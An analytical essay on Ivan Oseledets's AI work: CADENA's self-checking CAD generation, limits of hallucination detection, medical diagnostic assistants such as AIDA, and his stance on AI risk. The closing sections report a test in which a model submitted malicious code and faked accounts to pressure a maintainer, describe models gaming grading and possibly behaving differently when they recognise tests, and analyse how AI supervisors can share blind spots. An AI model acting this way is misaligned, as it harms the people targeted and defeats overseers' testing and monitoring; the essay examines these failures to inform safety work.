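CADENA, Oseledets's other example, has a much better way of finding its mistakes. He described it to Vedomosti as joint work by Anton Konushin's team, AIRI's FusionBrain laboratory and SberAI, and he is not among its authors. Its input is a mesh, a surface made of triangles, which a scanner can produce. An engineer can print a mesh but cannot easily widen a hole in it, because the file contains only triangles. CADENA's output is a short program of the kind engineers use, such as "make a cylinder of this diameter, then cut a hole here", and an engineer can change every dimension in it.

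In *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program one operation at a time, whereas earlier systems mostly wrote the whole program at once. After each operation, ordinary geometry software builds the part so far. The system then overlays the target in green and the unfinished part in red, seen from eight directions. Green areas are missing material, red areas are excess, and yellow areas are where the two overlap. The model uses this picture to choose the next operation, for up to 20 steps. Finally, the system compares every intermediate version with the target and returns the best one, so a bad late step doesn't spoil the result.

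The comparison uses the overlap between two solids, A and B:

IoU = volume shared by A and B / volume covered by A or B

An IoU ("intersection over union") of 100% means that the shapes are identical, but a shape with a high score can still have a serious fault. Suppose a bracket has a volume of 950 cubic millimetres after 50 are removed for a bolt hole. If a system leaves out the hole, nobody can bolt the bracket to anything, yet it still scores 95%, because the solid has a volume of 1,000 and shares 950 with the target.

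CADENA averaged 91% on BenchCAD, a public test with almost 18,000 parts. Oseledets compared this with 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised ones. The figures match the paper, which gives 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 75% for a small model that the makers of BenchCAD had trained for the task. But in the paper's November version, Kabisov and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking. The other models saw one image with four views of the part. CADENA received the part's exact shape and chose its final answer by comparing candidates with the same shape that the test uses for grading. The other models also worked without tools, and Anthropic reports 82% for Claude Opus 5 with tools. The printed interview mentions none of this, and its sentence of caution comes after the figures for OCC-RAG.

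CADENA has also lost its lead over systems that do get the shape. *CADFather* (2026), in which a model coordinates several tools, reached 94.8% on BenchCAD under its own protocol in October. In November, *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) scored 98.1% on 56 parts from CADENA's own benchmark, where CADENA scored 89.0% and CADFather 91.9%.

An experiment in the paper gives better evidence for the value of checking than the comparison with chatbots. Kabisov and colleagues let the same model propose twelve operations at each step, built all twelve and kept the one closest to the target. On a collection of real mechanical parts, this raised the average overlap from 75.2% to 82.8% for a version that had learned only from examples. The share of programs that failed to produce a valid solid fell from 12% to 0.4%. The model had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from having a reliable way to discard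 bad proposals. Using the overlap as a reward during further training raised the average overlap further, to 88.2% with a single proposal per step. Kabisov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not trained a model on the same data to write the program in one go, so it is unclear how much of CADENA's advantage over older systems comes from working in steps.

Even this check, which measures how closely shapes overlap, misses some faults. A gear with one tooth too few overlaps almost perfectly with the correct gear. A many-sided prism can pass for a cylinder, although an engineer could not then change its diameter. To catch the second fault, the team devised another score that also compares which way the surfaces face. When they tried it as the training reward, the new score rose, but the overlap did not improve and results on the real parts got markedly worse. They went back to overlap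 for training and kept the new score for evaluation.

### Why text is harder to check

CADENA can check itself because the right answer, as a shape, is part of the question. Software can subtract one solid from another, get a number, and show where the difference lies, all without a human judge and as often as needed. (If the scan is of a worn part, the system will of course reproduce the wear as far as it can. It is faithful to the scan in the way that OCC-RAG is faithful to its passage.)

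When a question comes without a source text, there is nothing to subtract. Grounded answering lies somewhere in between. OCC-RAG cites and quotes the passages it uses, and a simple program could confirm that each quotation occurs in the passage. Savkin and colleagues describe no such check among the filters for their training data. It would be worth adding, but it would catch only invented quotations. Checking whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion requires interpreting what it means. In the Karen Hayes example, the model could quote every passage accurately and still attach Bauer to the wrong series.

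*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical result on how far automatic checking can go. It represents the truth as a set K of statements and a language model as the set G of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector is not given K, only a list of candidates for it. It receives true statements one after another and can check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate or to G. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict on whether the model hallucinates is correct and stays correct.

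They prove that this is possible only when the detector could also work out from the examples which candidate is K, and the mathematician Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that few collections of candidates allow that. A small case shows the difficulty. Imagine an endless list of statements, all of which the model can produce. Perhaps all are true, or perhaps only the first is, or only the first two, and so on. An opponent shows the detector the first statement over and over. If only that one is true, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually reach that verdict. At that moment the opponent moves on to the second statement and repeats it until the detector reaches the verdict again, then to the third, and so on for ever. Every statement on the list turns up in the end, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. The detector has nevertheless accused it infinitely many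 times. (The paper's own illustration, in which each candidate consists of the multiples of one number, does not work, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the candidate. The theorem does not depend on it.)

The difficulty disappears if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. It then flags the model only when it receives one that the model can produce. If the model hallucinates, this will eventually happen. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with expert feedback. The guarantee is weaker in practice than it may seem, because detection can take arbitrarily long and the labels must eventually cover every possible statement. A model may have passed so far only because the detector has not yet received a false statement that the model can produce.

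The theorem assumes a setting without prompts or source texts, so it does not apply directly to OCC-RAG. Its detector fails because it cannot identify which set of statements is the true one. This suggests that grounded answering removes that part of the problem, since the checker has the source passage and has to judge only one answer rather than everything the model could produce. The theorem does not rule out this kind of check.

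The checker needs a dependable test of whether the passage supports the answer. Karbasi and colleagues assume an equivalent test for their detector, which can check whether any statement belongs to any candidate. CADENA uses geometry software. For text, developers usually use another language model, as Savkin and colleagues did when they filtered their training data. According to Karbasi and colleagues, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were poor at spotting errors in other models' answers. Current models are much stronger, but they are still less reliable than a geometric calculation such as subtracting one solid from another.

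The alternatives also miss errors. Alansari and Luqman find that methods based on a model's uncertainty often miss errors made with confidence, and that asking the same question several times does poorly at catching subtle factual mistakes. They recommend combining methods. Checking against a good source is the best method for factual errors, but even a perfect checker of this kind would approve "Charles de Gaulle".

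## Deployed systems and the weight he gives to catastrophic risk

A diagnosis is harder to check than a machine part, because doctors often have no exact answer to compare it with. AIRI has still helped put at least two diagnostic systems into use, one of which Oseledets described to Vedomosti in October 2026. The institute had doctors act out consultations, with one playing the doctor and the other a patient with a particular disease. It collected about 2,000 chains of reasoning and used them to build a system with six stages and 16 agents. In 2025 the system was already working at SberZdorovye, Sberbank's online health service.

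He offered this as an example of why researchers need to work with companies. In his view, an archive of data is not enough for industrial AI, because developers also need to understand how a specialist makes decisions, allows for constraints, makes mistakes and corrects them. A medical record usually shows the final diagnosis but not the possibilities the doctor ruled out. Acted conversations can capture those, though an actor who knows the disease probably gives a tidier account than a frightened patient would.

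When Oseledets described the system, he did not say how often it is wrong or when a doctor has to review its advice. The closest thing to a published error rate is in a trade-press article, *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses* (Salmon, 2025), about a multi-agent assistant in the SberHealth app. This is probably the same system, though the article does not mention 16 agents. AIRI tested the assistant on 30 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It received each patient's age, sex and symptoms, and could then ask questions and request tests. It got 28 cases right, typically after three exchanges.

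Commenting on the test, Oseledets said multi-agent systems were now "capable of confidently identifying rare, masked pathologies". Thirty cases are too few to support much confidence, since with 28 right the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%. AIRI compared its 93% with 85% for a foreign system, apparently Microsoft's. But an assistant with a true accuracy of 85% would get at least 28 out of 30 about 15% of the time. The journal also publishes its cases with their solutions, so some may have been in the underlying model's training data. AIRI's researchers called the experiment exploratory and proposed adding cases from other journals.

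Salmon reports that people had used the assistant more than 160,000 times by August 2025, but gives no error rate for those uses and no rule for human review.

### Agreement between doctors

Such an error rate is hard to measure partly because doctors disagree. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*. Oseledets is the last of the eight authors, one of whom works at SberHealth. They collected 360 chats in which an actor played a patient, half with a doctor and half with a language model playing the doctor. Seven resident physicians and eight language models then read every chat and gave three possible diagnoses for each.

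Their measure compares two averages:

relative score = average agreement between the model and a doctor / average agreement between two doctors

A score above 1 means the model agrees with the doctors more than they agree with one another. When a single shared diagnosis among the three counted as agreement, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, GPT-4o 1.13 and Sberbank's GigaChat-Max 1.12. Kopanichuk and colleagues consider these differences too small to matter. Llama-405B scored 0.92.

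A high score does not show that the model is right. Suppose each doctor reading a certain chat has a 60% chance of answering "heartburn" and otherwise gives an answer that nobody else gives. Two doctors then agree 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A program that always answers "heartburn" agrees with a doctor 60% of the time, so it scores 0.60/0.36, or about 1.67. It would get the same score if the patient were having a heart attack. The actors in the first half of the chats had assigned diseases, so the correct answers were known, but Kopanichuk and colleagues do not report how often the doctors or the models gave them.

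They also needed a program to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing. It was right on 98% of test pairs, but most pairs plainly do not match and so are easy to classify. About 9% of the pairs it marked as the same were not. One of the paper's examples of a match pairs pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition that needs different treatment.

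### AIDA in Moscow's clinics

AIDA is a diagnostic assistant used in Moscow's clinics. Umerenkov, Nesterov and colleagues describe it in *AI Diagnostic Assistant (AIDA)*, and Oseledets supervised the project as one of two senior authors. AIDA reads a patient's health record and picks one of 95 common diagnoses. The suggestion appears when the doctor reaches the diagnosis field of the electronic form, and the doctor can ignore it. If the model's uncertainty is above a set limit, which happens in about 10% of relevant visits, the doctor sees a notice that the record does not contain enough data.

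To test AIDA, the team had three experienced doctors review 3,500 real cases and took a diagnosis as correct where at least two of them agreed. By that standard AIDA was right 87.7% of the time, and the doctors who had originally seen the patients were right 91.7% of the time. The test somewhat favoured AIDA. The team had chosen the 95 diagnoses because AIDA already did well on them, and every test case had a diagnosis from that list, whereas some patients in a clinic have a disease that isn't on it.

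The most useful figures concern disagreements. Under a slightly stricter count, which treats near-synonymous codes as different, the results for every 1,000 cases were:

| | AIDA right | AIDA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 779 | 121 |
| Doctor wrong | 82 | 18 |

Umerenkov and colleagues suggest that AIDA's advice could raise accuracy to 98.2%, the share of cases in which the doctor, AIDA or both were right. That would require a doctor to accept all 82 good corrections and reject all 121 bad ones. A more realistic doctor might accept half of the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones, gaining 41 correct diagnoses and losing 24. If the doctor accepted a third of the bad ones instead, the benefit would disappear. AIDA's value therefore depends on how well doctors judge its advice, which the test did not measure. In surveys, young specialists found AIDA especially helpful, but they may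 be the least able to tell when to overrule it.

After launch, the team monitored how often AIDA was highly uncertain and how often doctors agreed with it. A rise in uncertainty or a fall in agreement would prompt retraining. The agreement rate in use was 84.3%. This monitoring is a sensible way to detect changes in the data, but it would not detect doctors who had started to copy AIDA's suggestions. Copying would raise the agreement rate, so the system would appear to be working better while doctors were checking it less independently. The team could test for copying by hiding AIDA's suggestion in a random sample of visits and comparing the agreement rates.

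### From prototype to product

AIDA also illustrates the gap Oseledets described to Vedomosti between a scientific prototype and the finished product a company expects. The team trained the model on data from an analytical database that was too slow to query during an appointment. For live use they had to fetch the records from another system, convert them to the same format and load two years of every patient's history in advance, which took several months. An accuracy score would not reflect this work, but a mistake in it could make an accurate model useless.

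Oseledets thinks research expertise can help a company judge a model's quality, the limits of its methods and whether it suits a particular task. He also wants organisations that can finish academic work, pass it to businesses and help each side know what to expect of the other. He was explaining why AIRI had opened a consulting arm, so the institute has a commercial interest in the point, but it is still reasonable. For example, a company that knows only AIDA's 87.7% figure might install it in another region, although Umerenkov and colleagues warn that its performance is tied to the Moscow system on which they trained it.

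### What he leaves to people

AIRI has also built a system of scientific agents with Innopolis and ITMO, two Russian technology universities. Oseledets said the system can take a task, read the literature, run experiments on cloud servers and write up the results as an article. He suggested that it could also help with peer review, including the first selection of manuscripts. But he told Vedomosti that scientists would not disappear, because people are needed at least to propose hypotheses, find patterns and understand results.

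He had said similar things in September 2026, at a youth festival in Yekaterinburg. He named common sense, setting tasks and asking the right questions as increasingly valuable skills, according to Tatar-inform (2026), in *Ученый Оселедец назвал главные навыки человека в эпоху искусственного интеллекта*, which relayed a report by the news agency TASS. He said AI is good at going through options but struggles when it has no initial ideas to work from, and that people should be able to find analogies quickly and see what works and what doesn't. He also expected AI to speed up work that now takes ten years or more, such as designing aircraft and drugs, as Regions.ru (2026), in *Самолеты и лекарства быстрее*, reported from TASS. In that report he listed proposing ideas and finding analogies among the things AI would help with, so he does not seem to have a strict division of labour between people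 and AI in mind.

In these remarks, Oseledets mostly describes what AI does badly and says little about who should be responsible for the result. The difference matters as models improve. If people propose hypotheses only because machines are poor at it, machines will take over the job once they are better. But a hospital might still require a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis that a machine makes more accurately, because somebody has to answer for it. AIDA keeps a person responsible in this way by leaving the decision to the doctor. Oseledets comes closest to this approach when he lists understanding results as a human task, and when he says that his students at Moscow State University should learn to think independently and assess existing solutions critically.

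### Foreign models and children

The risk he names most directly is dependence on foreign technology. He told Vedomosti that Russia needs to know how to build its own models because it may lose access to ready-made foreign ones, and because nobody can develop the technology further without understanding how to make it.

The risk of losing access is greatest for models that run on a foreign company's servers, since the company can cut off a customer at any time. A downloaded model keeps working. AIRI built OCC-RAG from downloadable Chinese models, so a cut-off would not disable it, but the institute might not get the next generation to build on. Oseledets's argument about knowing how to make models applies both to losing current models and to not getting new ones. It does not show that a domestic model would be more accurate, nor did he claim this.

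Oseledets told RIA Novosti (2026), in *ИИ можно использовать с десяти лет, заявил профессор РАН*, that it seemed to him children could start using AI at about ten, when a certain awareness forms and the prefrontal cortex and analytical thinking begin to develop. He added that AI develops children's imagination in a certain way, and he proposed that educators work out how to use it for a child's benefit. The age is a mathematician's rough personal judgment. The prefrontal cortex develops from infancy into a person's twenties, with no clear threshold at ten. A child's ability to question a fluent but false answer probably matters more than age, and that ability depends partly on teaching.

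### Loss of control

There is no known public statement by Oseledets on whether AI could escape human control or destroy humanity, whether AI development should be paused, or how governments should regulate it. He may have discussed these subjects in a talk that was poorly documented. The lack of a known statement is not evidence that he considers the danger remote, serious, or outside his field.

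Neither his public comments on advanced AI nor his 2023 result on harmful prompts shows how much weight he gives to catastrophic risk. He told Vedomosti that Russia's school of mathematics and physics was turning to creating models, including "strong AI", a Russian term for AI with broad, human-like abilities. He spoke of it as an ambitious research goal and did not mention danger. That does not show that he thinks it safe, since some developers who pursue such systems also warn about them. The 2023 result concerns how a hostile user can use prompts to draw bad text out of a model, and is not evidence that a model will act against people on its own.

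Other Russian specialists have taken positions, and they differ:

- Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO sees no serious grounds for leading developers' fears of losing control. Even if the decisions of neural networks become too complex for people to follow, he argues, people will not necessarily have lost control of their behaviour, according to Lenta.ru (2026), in *В России оценили риски утраты контроля над искусственным интеллектом*.
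- Sergei Kuznetsov of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow considers the threats real but thinks that effective international control would be extremely hard to arrange, as RT (2026), in *Аналитик Кузнецов*, reported.
- Vyacheslav Beresnev, who runs an association of AI laboratories, regards information and cyber warfare as the main near-term danger, ahead of a "machine uprising", according to Regions.ru (2026), in *Эксперт назвал главную опасность развития искусственного интеллекта*.
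- Gennady Krasnikov, the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has proposed that one AI should oversee the development of another, as Moscow 24 (2026), in *Глава РАН Красников предложил поручить одному ИИ контроль за развитием другого*, reported.

Oseledets holds the title of professor of the same Academy, but that does not commit him to its president's proposal.

### Present failures and a possible takeover

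Oseledets's position contrasts sharply with the strongest warnings abroad. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *Sock puppets*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. CADENA's developers met a harmless version of this problem when their new training score rose while results on real parts got worse. Christiano fears the same mismatch in systems that can act in the world.

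A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 gives some idea of what such actions might look like. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, reports that the institute found no resulting harm. When its staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so it does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, and it was a long way from a takeover. But it shows that a model can correctly answer that an action is harmful and still take it. AIDA's accuracy test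 and the robustness certificates that Oseledets helped to develop check only whether answers are right or stay the same, so neither would detect that kind of failure.

Oseledets has not argued that developers should prioritize either today's errors or the risk of losing control of AI systems, although his projects provide evidence for both positions.

The case for starting with today's errors is that they already happen on a large scale and can be measured. AIDA made over three million recommendations in its first year. At the error rate from the test, about 370,000 would have been wrong. Developers can count such errors, change the model and see whether the number falls. They can't do that with an AI takeover, and forecasts of one depend on assumptions about systems that do not yet exist. Work on today's errors may also help with future systems, since a hospital that learns when to distrust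 a model's diagnosis learns something about supervising machines in general.

However, unlike a mistake in a clinic, which can usually be corrected, a takeover might leave nobody able to correct anything. Even a small probability of takeover could therefore justify a great deal of work in advance, and if Christiano is right about the three years, there is little time left to start. Greater reliability could even add to the danger, because people tend to hand more decisions to a system that is rarely wrong and to check it less closely. The Mythos test also shows that a model's ability to recognize harm does not ensure that it will avoid causing it, so better answers alone will not solve the problem.

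Both sides need a way to verify what a system does, and this shared need may guide priorities better than the choice between present and future. This argument is not Oseledets's either. For ordinary diagnostic errors, verification mainly requires a better standard than the opinion of other doctors. Later test results and the patient's recovery would provide one, at least for some diseases. An average error rate is then fairly easy to estimate. AIDA's test, with 3,332 usable cases, estimated its accuracy to within about one percentage point.

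Rare and serious failures are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. This works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In the UK institute's tests, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often produced statements that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may be a real improvement, or it may be partly because the models recognized the test.

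Krasnikov's proposal runs into the same difficulty. Suppose an agent takes a harmful step in 1% of tasks and a supervising AI misses 10% of such steps. If the supervisor's misses are unrelated to what makes the agent fail, only 0.1% of tasks end in an undetected harmful step. If similar training data has given both systems the same blind spot, the supervisor may miss nearly all of them, and the figure stays close to 1%. A developer would have to test the supervisor on harmful steps that people had planted, and the test would show little about how well it catches kinds of harm that nobody had thought to plant.
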